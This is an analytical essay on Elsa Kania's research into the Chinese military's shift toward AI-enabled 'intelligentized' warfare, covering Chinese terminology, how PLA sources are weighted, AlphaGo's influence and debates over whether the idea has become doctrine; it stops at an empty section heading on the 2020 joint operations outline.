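# Elsa Kania on the Chinese military's shift from informatized to intelligentized warfare

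## The Chinese terms and the texts that carry them

Elsa B. Kania is an American analyst of the Chinese military and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Her CNAS staff page, *Elsa B. Kania*, lists Chinese military strategy, command and emerging technologies among her subjects. Since 2017 she has argued that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expects artificial intelligence to change war as thoroughly as information technology did.

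Kania reads Mandarin and works from publicly available sources: government plans, newspapers, technical papers and, in her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution* (2025), military textbooks and journals. According to its cover page, her *Command Confrontation* (2025), a paper on Chinese command written for a NATO project, uses only open sources. Her argument therefore depends on the meaning of a few Chinese words and on how strong each kind of text is as evidence.

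### Three forms of war

Mechanization (机械化) means equipping a force with engine-powered and armoured machines such as tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) means building information technology and networks into that force, so that war depends on gathering and sharing information. Intelligentization (智能化) is the stage that PLA writers expect next. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes it as a stage in which AI becomes as integral to fighting as information technology is in today's informatized war.

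In a hypothetical case, an enemy warship enters waters that the PLA watches. In a mechanized force, the crew of a patrol aircraft sees the ship and radios its position to headquarters, where an officer marks it on a chart. The commander looks for a destroyer or bomber within reach and gives the order by voice. The machines are powerful, but people have to relay all the information between them, and the ship has moved by the time the destroyer or bomber arrives.

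In an informatized force, satellites, coastal radars and aircraft feed one network. A ship's position appears within seconds at headquarters, aboard a destroyer and at a missile battery ashore, and it keeps updating. Staff officers still have to work out whether the dot on the screen is a warship or a tanker, and which battery should fire. This is easy with one dot, but with four thousand they have more data than they can read. Kania thought in 2017 that informatization had already brought the PLA new difficulties in processing and using what its sensors collect.

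In an intelligentized force, software compares a ship's radar return, satellite image and route, and labels it a frigate. It estimates where the frigate will be in twenty minutes and ranks possible strikes by battery, number of missiles and direction of approach. The commander picks one, approves whichever is ranked first, or, in the more radical versions, leaves the choice to the machine. The sensors and missiles may be the same as before, but software has taken over the staff's work of turning data into a decision.

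Official policy is to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time. Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, has repeatedly called for their "integrated development", according to Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study for the German think tank SWP. Some PLA officers instead describe intelligentization as one stage in a sequence. Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the General Staff's informatization department, said China's information revolution was moving from digitalization to networking and then to intelligentization.

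Software that ranks strikes is no use to a battery without a network link, or to a navy whose ships cannot get within range. The PLA also turned to AI before it had finished mechanizing. At its 2017 Congress, the Party was still setting 2020 as the deadline for fully mechanizing the ground forces.

### Translating 智能化

The last character of 智能化 works much like "-ize" or "-ization" in English, and the first two mean intelligence, in a person or a machine. Translators have made several things of it. In the English edition of its 2015 defence white paper, the Chinese government used "smart" for weapons of this kind. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* has "intelligentized" for the same word in the 2019 edition, which placed warfare of that kind "on the horizon". Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), of the American research organisation CNA, write of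 "intelligent warfare". (Informatization has a double too. Many analysts write "informationization" for the same Chinese word.)

Kania notes in a footnote to *Battlefield Singularity* that 智能化 names a process, the transformation of an army or an economy through AI, and also serves as an adjective for any system with AI in it, from an autonomous drone to a "smart" device. A PLA author who writes of a 智能化 missile may mean only that its seeker recognises images, while one who writes of 智能化 war is making a claim about how all future armies will fight. A rising count of the word in Chinese journals is therefore weak evidence for anything until someone has read it in context.

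Kania gives two reasons for settling on the clumsy "intelligentization". *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science (AMS), had used it in English, and it preserves the parallel with "informatization". That parallel isn't quite neutral, because it inclines readers to believe that one form of war will succeed the other, which "smart weapons" would not do. But the parallel exists in the Chinese, where both words end in the same character, and a translation that hid it would lose something that PLA writers intend.

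She has also conceded that the concept is hard to define precisely, and that PLA authors use it in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways. Other analysts also define it differently. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, limits it to AI and calls intelligentization a top priority of Xi's. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, also includes robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. In 2021, the Washington think tank CSBA reported in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition, let alone a formal plan. Without a definition, nobody can say when an army has become intelligentized.

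### How a judgment about war becomes strategy

These terms matter because the PLA ties its planning to them. Chinese officers use the phrase "form of war" (战争形态) for the way armies fight in a given period. The CMC's judgment about the form of war helps shape the military strategic guideline, the top-level statement of what kind of war the PLA must prepare to fight.

M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, explained how the guidelines work in *China's New Military Strategy*, published in China Brief. A guideline identifies the main opponent and the main geographic direction of a possible conflict. It also sets general principles for operations and the "basis of preparations for military struggle", meaning the characteristics of the wars China will have to fight. This basis usually rests on an assessment of the form of war. When the CMC decides the form of war has changed, it rewrites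 the basis, and training, equipment and organisation are supposed to follow.

The wording changed gradually. In 1993, after watching the Gulf War, the Chinese leadership told the PLA to prepare for "local wars" (limited wars, in practice around China's periphery) under modern, especially high-technology, conditions. In 2004 this became local wars "under the conditions of informationization", and in the defence white paper of May 2015, "informationized local wars". Kania spells the word "informatized".

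The last change removed four Chinese characters. An AMS researcher explained at the time that information had gone from being an important condition of war to playing the dominant role. Fravel reads the revision as an adjustment to existing strategy rather than a dramatic departure, but one with consequences for doctrine, training and command. For intelligentization to reach this level, the CMC would have to write it into the same phrase. Wirth found that, as of May 2025, the word had not yet become a programmatic formula.

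The operational regulations rank below the guideline and are binding rules for operations and training at the campaign and tactical levels. They are the closest thing the PLA has to doctrine. Finkelstein (2021), in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, notes that the PLA has no single term for "doctrine" and instead uses the terms operations regulations, operational methods and operations laws. Kania traced the history of the regulations in *When Will the PLA Finally Update Its Doctrine?* (2017), for The Diplomat. The PLA began work on the first set around 1958, under the influence of translated Soviet doctrine, and finished it in 1964. Further generations followed in the 1970s, the 1980s and 1999, the last in response to the 1993 guideline.

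The CMC changed the guideline in 2004 and again before the 2015 white paper, but no fifth generation appeared. Reports in March 2008 described it as complete and awaiting only the CMC's approval, but no announcement came. In November 2020 the CMC issued new trial guidelines for joint operations, which Finkelstein calls the first update of joint doctrine in twenty years. After China's leaders accept that the form of war has changed, the rules that bind officers can take well over a decade to catch up. A new phrase in a Chinese military journal may therefore appear long before those rules reflect it.

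### Which texts carry weight

Specialists on the PLA sort their sources by who wrote them and whose views they represent. In *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, Wuthnow and Fravel (2022) call a source authoritative if it represents the views of the PLA or the Party on military affairs. They call publications by PLA organisations, or by individuals in a position to know about the strategy, "authoritative but not definitive". The texts Kania uses can be sorted more finely, into about six ranks.

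Xi's reports to the Party Congress, the white papers and the guidelines are the highest-level texts. They are the best evidence of what the leadership has decided and which vocabulary everyone below it must use, but they contain little about how the PLA would carry out those decisions. China also doesn't openly publish the contents of the guidelines when they change. Jiang Zemin's speech introducing the 1993 guideline did not come out until 2006.

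Outside analysts have little to go on and must reconstruct them from indirect evidence. To work out when the most recent change was made, Fravel counted how often "winning informationized local wars" had appeared in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper. He found fifty uses, thirty-eight of them after the middle of August 2014, and concluded that the CMC had probably made its decision that summer, most of a year before the white paper.

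Not everyone ranks white papers so highly. China Brief's *Special Issue on 2015 Defense White Paper on Military Strategy* (2015) placed that year's paper below a 2013 PLA strategy textbook, arguing that the government had written the white paper mainly for foreigners. The disagreement confuses authority with candour. A white paper publicly commits the Chinese government, so it is better evidence of whether the leadership has endorsed an idea. A textbook makes no such commitment, but it is written to explain war to officers who may have to fight one, which makes it the better source for what senior officers are learning about the idea.

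The operational regulations rank second in authority but are among the least useful texts, because the PLA doesn't release them. When the CMC issued its joint guidelines in 2020, Finkelstein collected 37 Chinese articles about them and found that most repeated the same official phrases. An analyst can learn from such coverage that a document exists, when it took effect and roughly what it is for, but can only guess whether it mentions AI.

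Researchers therefore rely heavily on the textbooks. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*. AMS, the PLA's main research institute for strategy and doctrine, and the National Defense University (NDU), its senior officer school, have published separate books under that title. AMS published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. NDU published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. The 2017 revision is important to Kania's later argument.

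Kania called these books authoritative in *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* (2015). Wuthnow is a little more careful in his China Brief article, where he says they aren't doctrine per se but their authors probably had access to the guidelines and other non-public material. A new passage in a revised edition is therefore decent evidence that the people who run military education want commanders to absorb an idea. It is also fair evidence that the idea is consistent with the secret strategy, but it can't show that any unit trains that way.

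*China Military Science*, the AMS journal, ranks a step lower. It publishes work by people who advise the CMC, and its articles occasionally confirm a fact of policy. Wuthnow and Fravel, for example, cite one as part of their evidence that China adopted a new strategy in 2019. But the journal mostly publishes arguments, which researchers can use to see which questions the PLA's theorists consider open.

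Signed articles in *PLA Daily* come next, and these are the easiest to misuse. Although the paper is official, a colonel writing on its theory page speaks for himself and can't bind anyone, so his article doesn't establish what "the PLA believes". Very often he is asking for something the PLA doesn't have. In 2017 Kania quoted a *PLA Daily* commentary in which a researcher at the CMC's joint command centre called for new joint regulations and training materials. The commentary is sound evidence that these were missing or out of date, but not of what the CMC would put in them. A signed article does show that the editors of an official newspaper found the view fit to print. Kania reasonably takes it seriously when officers from several institutions keep returning to one idea, although they may all be copying the same approved phrase.

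Books and articles that individual academics write on their own account rank lowest. One theorist whom CSBA read suggested that *Star Wars* would become a reality. Such writing shows how speculative ideas in the field can get, and sometimes where an idea started.

The order needs adjusting for the author's job. AMS had a department for operational theories and regulations that traditionally led the drafting of regulations, and Kania argued that publications by its directors and researchers deserved particular attention for that reason. A signed essay by one of them isn't policy, but it may tell an outsider more than a journal article by an instructor at a provincial academy.

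Kania cautioned in a footnote to *Battlefield Singularity* that when she writes "the PLA", she doesn't mean that its leaders hold one view, and that technical officers and commanders probably differ. She had also talked with PLA academics, including some from NDU, and reported that they knew the concept of intelligentization and that some had begun to bring AI into their teaching. She found no agreed theory of AI in warfare among them, and no formal PLA strategy for it.

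## 2016 and 2017: AlphaGo and the "Battlefield Singularity" report

The concept these academics recognised had been in Chinese military writing for more than a decade. Engineers in the missile industry were exploring "missile intelligentization" by 2004. Pang Hongliang, a professor at NDU's Strategic Research Institute, had published a book on the subject in the early 2000s, and on 28 January 2016 *PLA Daily* printed his article "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". Six weeks later the computer program AlphaGo began beating one of the world's best Go players, and the idea gained a much larger audience.

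### The American plan and the Go match

Kania cites Pang's article as an example of how closely the PLA was following the Third Offset, a US Defense Department strategy for keeping ahead of rivals through AI, robotics and big data. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, listed learning machines, autonomous weapons and several kinds of human-machine teamwork among its building blocks. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and its writers feared that AI would open another "generational gap".

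PLA writers also borrowed terms such as "human-machine coordination" and "human-machine fusion", mainly from American writing and often without clear definitions, Kania notes. PLA researchers studied Deep Green, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran in the mid-2000s. DARPA wanted software that would generate courses of action for a commander, compare them and predict their outcomes. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led war-gaming research at NDU, lectured on Deep Green in July 2016, and an NDU academic asked Kania about it. Part of the Chinese literature on AI is therefore commentary on American plans, which makes it weak evidence for predicting how the two militaries will differ.

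AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. Kania pointed out that the PLA, which usually draws its lessons from other countries' wars, had drawn this one from a game. In a 2017 *PLA Daily* article, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

In Go, unlike in war, both players see the whole board, neither can break the rules, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Chen and Zhou recognised part of the problem, warning that algorithms need huge amounts of data, that an army struggles to collect enough on its own forces, let alone the enemy's, and that the art of command could not yet be automated.

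Within weeks of the match, researchers from AMS, NDU and the National University of Defense Technology met to discuss what it meant for command. *China Military Science* published a summary of the discussion in April 2016. Kania relies on the summary for several points, including the fear of a generational gap and the PLA's habit of measuring itself against the United States. The summary is good evidence of what leading theorists thought important, but it was not binding.

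An article of 15 August 2016 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, carries more weight because the CMC's Joint Staff Department signed it. The department cited AlphaGo's victory five months earlier as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support, and called for the PLA to use AI in building a joint command system. The department was asking for software to help commanders decide, and nothing Kania reports from the article suggests replacing them.

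### Three texts in 2017

In *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, her testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 23 February, Kania (2017) said that the PLA was advancing its unmanned weapons and putting AI to military use. Both the title and the opening lines mention drones before AI. The same week, in *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, published in The National Interest, she linked Chinese progress in AI to military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, people and money between the civilian and military sectors.

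By June her emphasis had moved from drones to command. Her essay *数字化*, in the online military journal The Strategy Bridge, discussed AlphaGo, Deep Green and the idea of a battlefield "singularity". Its full Chinese title lists Wang Kebin's three stages of the information revolution.

On 28 November, CNAS (2017) published *Battlefield Singularity*, a report with more than three hundred endnotes. Since the June essay, the Chinese government had issued a national AI plan in July, and Xi had endorsed military intelligentization in October. The plan aimed to make China the world's premier centre of AI innovation by 2030 and named command decision-making among the uses of AI in defence.

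### From what officers write to what the PLA may do

Kania begins her argument with PLA authors' expectation that AI will transform war. She infers from this and from the PLA's habits that the Chinese approach may differ from the American one in its use of civilian industry, the breadth of its plans and the role it gives AI in command. She then raises the possibility that the PLA will accept removing humans from some decisions.

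Kania has strong evidence that people in the Chinese military expected AI to transform warfare, though it does little to show whether they were right. Besides the workshop and the Joint Staff Department's article, she cites Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. In March 2017 he said that AI would bring a profound military revolution and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Li Renbo and Huang Jin were more cautious, arguing on the PLA's news site that September that AI was not all-powerful and that the military should apply it where real requirements called for it. Kania herself saw a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm".

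Kania's evidence for military-civil fusion consists of organisations and contracts. Xi chaired a new Party commission on it. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, had been licensed to do business with the PLA since 2014 and was apparently working with it on a voice module. Li Deyi was both a PLA major general and chairman of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. These facts show that channels existed, but not how much useful technology passed through them. Kania acknowledges that fusion had often been "far from reality", partly because the PLA preferred to buy from the state arms industry, and that private companies might not be eager to help. She concludes that the PLA "may" have the greater capacity to use civilian advances.

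Kania's case is weaker when she argues that the PLA might bring AI into every part of the force, while the US military was concentrating on a few missions of immediate use. Her main American example is Project Maven, which set out to automate the analysis of drone video and to have an algorithm in a war zone by the end of 2017. She is therefore comparing Chinese research and aspirations with an American programme close to deployment. The contrast is also hard to reconcile with her own finding that Chinese projects matched American priorities fairly closely. A long list of projects may reflect a broad strategy, or just many institutes using a popular term to attract funding. Kania herself raised the possibility that the PLA's services would use intelligentization to argue for a larger share of resources.

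Kania's argument is stronger on command. The Joint Staff Department had asked for AI in command, NDU was researching it, and PLA authors repeatedly discussed Deep Green. The interest has lasted. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found requests for AI decision-support systems among the PLA's procurement notices of 2023 and 2024. But Deep Green, the programme that PLA researchers most wanted to learn from, was American, so the difference between the two militaries in 2017 was one of emphasis.

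Kania writes that the PLA "anticipates" a transformation of war and "is pursuing" military uses of AI. She is describing possibilities rather than making forecasts when she writes that its approach "could" diverge from the American one and that it "could" prove less averse to taking humans out of the loop.

The last claim has the least evidence behind it. Kania observed that PLA authors had written little about the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. She also quoted Work's prediction that authoritarian regimes would naturally gravitate towards full automation, but this was an American official's guess about rival governments. China had called at the United Nations in December 2016 for the regulation of fully autonomous weapons, but she advised scepticism because the PLA tends to treat international law as something to exploit. Her only other support is a Chinese article about the speed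 of future combat.

### Chen Hanghui's singularity

Military writers distinguish three roles for a human in a decision. Suppose missiles are approaching a ship. With a human in the loop, the defence system identifies each missile and waits for an officer to approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. Air and missile defences were already highly automated in 2017, because an officer may have only seconds to approve a shot.

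Chen Hanghui applied this thinking to whole battles. His article "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" appeared on China Military Online, the PLA's news site, on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. As Kania summarises it, AI and human-machine integration will speed up decisions and operations until the human mind can't keep pace, a point known as the battlefield singularity. Chen expects that commanders will then be unable to stay "in the loop", taking part in each decision, but will keep ultimate authority from a position "on the loop". Intelligent machines will do most of the fighting, while humans plan, administer and command.

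Chen worked at the Nanjing Army Command College. He didn't write for AMS or the CMC, so his article is relatively weak evidence of official thinking. Kania still took her report's title from it. She attributes the idea of a singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", but the endnotes for the term in both the report and the June essay cite only Chen.

Kania's conclusion also goes further than what Chen described. In her summary of his article, humans move from in the loop to on it, but elsewhere in the report she writes that people within the PLA recognise that future war could require taking humans *out* of the loop. There can be little difference in practice, since an officer who has three seconds to veto forty shots is supervising in name only, and Kania may have had cases like this in mind. Chen, however, wanted commanders to keep final authority. In a footnote, Kania added that the PLA probably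 had no consensus on the question, but that its thinkers' open discussion of it was notable.

Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya, both of NDU, shared Chen's premise about speed. Kania cites their July 2016 article in *China Military Science*, on command in the intelligentized era, for the growing need for speed of thought on the battlefield, which could increase reliance on AI, and for the view that AI will inevitably enter command decisions. The article appeared in a more prominent journal than Chen's text, but the idea Kania takes from it is less dramatic.

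In 2019 Kania found insufficient evidence that the PLA would remove humans from decisions. In a 2021 footnote, she wrote that she didn't consider Chen's perspective official or entirely authoritative, but that similar sentiments recurred in reasonably authoritative writings. That recurrence is a fair reason to take the worry about speed seriously, but we can't infer from it which remedy the PLA will choose.

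*人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田, 2020), a survey of the same literature written at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, suggests that most PLA authors expected it to become the norm for AI and human commanders to make decisions jointly and complement each other. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting at the front, and people would withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and direct campaigns. This is close to Chen's division of labour and leaves humans in charge.

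Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, later used the phrase "battlefield singularity" in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book, he calls the point at which humans can't keep up with machine combat a "singularity" in warfare. American readers could take this danger seriously whether or not the PLA had adopted Chen's idea.

### Centralized command, unseen software and a war game

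PLA commanders like to keep decisions at the top. Information technology had made this habit worse by letting senior officers bypass the levels below them and direct units and even individual weapons, a practice called "skip-echelon command". In her June essay for The Strategy Bridge, Kania treated this as a reason to expect the PLA to rely more on AI, since leaders who distrust their subordinates may prefer a machine.

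By November Kania had added the opposite possibility, that leaders who won't delegate to a colonel may not delegate to software either. She now thought an imminent move to full autonomy unlikely. Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party as corrupt and incompetent, and the army, which answers to the Party, might hesitate to use machines that could embarrass it. Since reluctance to delegate could lead to either more automation or less, it can't be used to predict which. Kania said it was too early for a clear conclusion, and she studied Chinese command at much greater length in her later work.

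Kania said in June that there "may" be a point at which a human in the loop becomes a liability, and in November that there "inevitably" would be contexts where this happens. This is her own judgment about fast combat, for the American military as much as the Chinese, and not a finding about PLA intentions.

The best evidence that the PLA was building AI for command, and not just writing about it, was the work of Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology. Since 2006, the team had been trying to make command systems more intelligent. By December 2015 it had reportedly completed a new system and supplied it to some units, at least for experiments. Admirers called the system an "external brain" for commanders.

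Kania took this as a sign that the PLA could be on track to improve its command of joint operations. Yet her main sources were admiring profiles of Liu that state media ran in December 2015, and she conceded that they gave no detail on what the system did. "External brain" could describe either software that plots units on a map or software that recommends an attack. According to *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a later study from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), still nobody outside the PLA can accurately measure how far it has integrated AI into its forces.

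In September 2017, the China Institute of Command and Control held the finals of a national war-gaming contest at NDU's Joint Operations College, where an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat leading human teams by seven to one. Kania includes the contest in her discussion of simulation and training. The PLA has little combat experience and relies heavily on war games, and Hu Xiaofeng was working towards an artificial "Blue Force", the PLA's name for a mock enemy, that officers could fight in exercises. A program that beats good players would be a useful opponent for them.

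The score doesn't show that the system could command troops. Kania doesn't describe the rules, the size of the forces or how much each side could see. Any war game runs on a model that its designers wrote, and a program can win by exploiting the model's quirks. Real commanders must also deal with jammed radios, subordinates who misunderstand orders, and reports that are false in ways no designer thought of. Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao's warning about missing data applies here too. A game can produce as many records of simulated battles as its users want, but they will all contain any mistake the designers made about how the enemy fights.

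### The trade press and Jeffrey Ding

Kania called her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative" and listed questions she couldn't yet answer, including when China's AI would be mature and reliable enough for use in a conflict. By contrast, Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* gave a date, saying her report described an AI superpower that "could effectively destroy the American military by 2030".

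In Kania's report, 2030 is the target date in China's national AI plan, a goal for research and industry, not her own prediction. She also wrote that the United States remained ahead in AI for the time being. The alarm did have some basis in the report. In the executive summary, she urges the US military to recognise the PLA as a "true peer competitor" and mentions the singularity. A journalist who read only the summary would not have learned that the PLA had no formal AI strategy, which Kania states in a footnote and again late in the main text, or that it had no agreed theory, which she states in another footnote.

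Jeffrey Ding (2018) made a more careful challenge the following March in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's whole AI strategy from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thanked Kania, among others, for comments. Shephard Media's *Insight* quotes Ding as calling Chinese academic writing on AI and the revolution in military affairs "largely abstract and speculative". It also reports that, according to his study, China faced as many hurdles as the United States in turning AI into military strength.

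Kania had already conceded most of this, writing that the PLA was in the early stages of "speculation and experimentation". She and Ding can still disagree about how much speculation is worth as evidence. Kania treats it as an early stage of military innovation, which a rival should therefore watch. Her historical example is the Soviet Union, which was the first to see how information technology would change war. It devised the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a concept for linking sensors directly to long-range weapons, while the United States led in the technology itself.

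The Soviet example supports Ding's argument as much as Kania's. The Soviet theorists were right about the future of war, but their insight didn't give their army the means to fight it. Kania answered that the PLA already had the necessary technology in 2017. Essays by PLA officers aren't enough to verify that claim about Chinese laboratories and factories.

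## 2017 to 2021: official endorsement and the question of doctrine

On 18 October 2017, about six weeks before CNAS published Kania's report, Xi Jinping told the Party's 19th Congress that China would speed up military intelligentization. Until then, the strongest official support for the idea had been the Joint Staff Department's article in *Qiushi*. A Congress report ranks far above such an article because it sets the whole Party's tasks for the next five years. After the Congress, officers who wrote in favour of intelligentization were elaborating Xi's policy.

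Xi gave the subject only one clause, in a sentence that also called for better joint operations and included no definition, deadline or list of weapons. Either better planning software at a headquarters or an army of robots would fit the wording. The speech is therefore very good evidence that the leadership had adopted the word, but it gives little indication of which version of the idea they had in mind.

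Four days later, Liu Guozhi, of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, said on state television that intelligentization was a strategic opportunity for the PLA to "turn sharply to surpass" (弯道超车). Kania explains that the phrase describes a car overtaking another by cutting inside it on a corner. In the existing form of war, the PLA would have to outdo the United States in aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and experience of joint operations. Some of the US lead in these areas may stop mattering if the form of war changes.

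The image of overtaking on a corner assumes that new technology will give the trailing military a chance to pass its rival, and that it can move fast enough to do so. Kania later acknowledged this difficulty by recommending an article by Andrea and Mauro Gilli on why China had not caught up. They argue that modern weapons are now too complex for a rival to copy easily, even with stolen designs. AI might be easier to acquire than a jet engine, since much of the research is public, but a military still has to fit it into ships, missiles and headquarters.

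Bresnick (2024) recounts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the word appeared again in the 2019 defence white paper, and that the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, directed the military to accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

### A textbook revised early

NDU also revised its *Science of Military Strategy* in 2017, only two years after the previous edition. The gap before that had been sixteen years, and Kania calls such a quick revision unusual. The new edition, edited by Xiao Tianliang, added a section on military competition in AI, which senior officers at NDU would now study.

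Kania contends in a footnote to her 2021 article that the NDU editions of 2015 and 2017 deserve greater attention, though many specialists give more weight to the 2013 edition from AMS. She has a good case for her subject, because the AMS book came out before AlphaGo and before the PLA's reorganization of 2015 and 2016, so it can't show whether the PLA's teachers took up AI afterwards. But AMS traditionally drafted the operational regulations, while NDU teaches officers, which is a reason to prefer the AMS book on questions about binding rules.

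The speed of the revision also has two possible explanations. NDU's strategists may have thought AI too important to wait for the next edition, or NDU, as a Party school, may have wanted its main textbook to match the leadership's vocabulary in a Congress year. Officers would read the new section either way, but only the first explanation would be much evidence that the strategists were convinced of AI's importance.

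### The Academy of Military Science takes a second job

Kania paid particular attention to AMS because the PLA's reforms gave it responsibility for technology as well as theory. After its reorganization in 2017, AMS ran a new institute for defence technology with a centre for AI research. In January 2018 state media reported that AMS had selected more than 120 scientists from across the armed forces to fill urgent needs. Xi visited that May and called for a high-level military research institution.

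AMS could now put theorists and engineers on the same project. Under the older arrangement, a theorist could describe an intelligentized headquarters without knowing whether anyone could build it, and engineers could end up building planning tools that no commander had asked for. In April 2018, *PLA Daily* described the AMS technology institute as trying out a "matrix" model, in which researchers keep a home department but join cross-departmental teams.

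This arrangement makes AMS writing more interesting as evidence, because AMS researchers work closer than most to both technical research and doctrine. But the academy has a new AI centre and benefits when the leadership believes that AI will decide wars, so its researchers' enthusiasm is partly an argument for their own budget. The 120 scientists are also a modest start for an organisation that is supposed to prepare armed forces of about two million people for a new form of war.

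### Algorithms, data and people

In the years after the Congress, AMS researchers and other PLA writers studied how an intelligentized force would win. Many concluded that the deciding factor would be algorithmic advantage, meaning better software for interpreting a situation and choosing a response. Suppose two navies have equally good radars and missiles, and each detects the same number of contacts, forty, half of them decoys. The navy whose software identifies the real warships first can fire first and wastes fewer missiles on decoys.

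Because they considered algorithms so important, PLA writers proposed attacking an enemy's AI and the data it depends on. An attacker might feed the software false radar returns, corrupt the examples used to train it to recognise ships, or cut the links that bring it fresh reports. Such attacks do not require better AI than the enemy's, so they appeal to the weaker side. They also threaten the PLA, which has to protect its own data. Liu Zhanyong, writing in *PLA Daily* in February 2019, called data the lifeblood of informatized and intelligentized operations.

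PLA writers also wanted a balance between human and machine. Lu Zhisheng described human-machine cooperation as the typical style of intelligentized operations. In May 2019, Chen Dongheng and Dong Julin used a phrase from Marxist theory, "dialectical relationships," for what the PLA needed to manage as it developed military AI. The subject is politically delicate because Mao taught that people, rather than weapons, decide wars. A Party army can't easily say that software now decides them, so its writers have an ideological as well as a practical reason to emphasize the human role. Their insistence on human control may be sincere, but the Party would also expect it of them.

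It is hard to judge how much agreement lies behind all this. On 17 October 2018, almost exactly a year after Xi's speech, *PLA Daily* published both Lu's article and a piece by You Guangrong on how AI would change warfare. That looks as much like an editorial campaign as a debate. Kania notes that some Chinese military writings were more sceptical and that disagreement probably persisted. Once a leader has endorsed an idea, doubting it in print is riskier than praising it, so doubts are better evidence of what authors think.

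### From a concept to a rule

None of these proposals was binding. In outline, researchers first write a concept, which describes how a force would fight and with what. They test it in simulations and war games, and units try it in exercises. Drafters then turn the concepts that pass these tests into regulations. The CMC approves the regulations, often for a trial period, and commanders train their troops to follow them.

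Turning a concept into regulations is the hard step. For software that ranks possible strikes on a warship, a concept can be as general as the claim that the side with the better software will win. Regulations must specify details that essays on algorithmic advantage leave out: which officer may approve the top-ranked strike, whether the political commissar (the Party's representative in the unit) must agree, how long the officer may wait for his superiors, and what the missile battery does when it loses contact with headquarters.

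In November 2018, Wang Yonghua asked on the PLA's news site how the military could "get through the whole link" of developing operational concepts, which suggests that the process was not working well.

In June 2019 Kania testified again before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and said it was "premature" to speak of formal doctrine for intelligentized operations. The timing supports her view, since the most recent full set of operational regulations was then twenty years old and the new ideas were still at the stage of articles and experiments. She spoke of doctrine more freely in *China's Military Is Becoming More Powerful by the Day*, an article for The National Interest, where she suggested that a "revolution in doctrinal affairs" appeared to be gradually under way, although the regulations remained opaque. The two statements are compatible,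 since an army can rewrite its rules for joint operations without having settled how to use AI.

### Mayer, Bresnick and the word "doctrine"

NDU revised its textbook again in August 2020. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls this edition a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and establishes AI, autonomy and big data in Chinese strategy. Mayer doesn't expect it to bring an immediate military advantage, and describes the book as a bet that China can narrow the gap by taking more risks. Mayer also finds that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to delegate them, which matches what Kania had suspected about Chinese commanders.

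The case for a turn in 2020 is weak. Mayer does not discuss the 2017 edition, which already had a section on AI competition, and gives no page references for the claims about the book. To show how Chinese thinkers regard artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level ability across most tasks, Mayer cites a Chinese article from 2024, which can't show what a textbook meant four years earlier. Wuthnow compared the 2017 and 2020 editions for China Brief. He found new detail on intelligentization and new material on political work, logistics and major war operations, but he did not think the book was a fundamental rethinking of China's strategy. He also noted that the PLA kept updating its strategy textbooks while its core texts on campaigns and tactics had grown old. An officer could therefore study intelligentized war in a strategy class but plan an operation from much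 older material.

Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote in June 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on precisely how AI fits into them. He considers the definitions "purposefully vague". He was writing nearly four years after the textbook in which Mayer sees the turn.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "doctrine." If it means what an army's senior school teaches about future war, intelligentization had entered Chinese doctrine by 2017, and Mayer's date is merely too late. If it means binding rules for operations, even an emphatic textbook can't establish that intelligentization is doctrine. The second meaning is closer to the PLA's own practice and to Kania's usage, and it is the one that matters for predicting how units would fight. Bresnick's observation doesn't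 prove that no such rules exist, because the PLA keeps its regulations secret and could have issued guidance on AI without releasing it. The public record supports the conclusion that the leadership endorsed the idea and NDU taught it, but no outsider has seen a rule that puts it into effect.

### The joint operations outline of 2020

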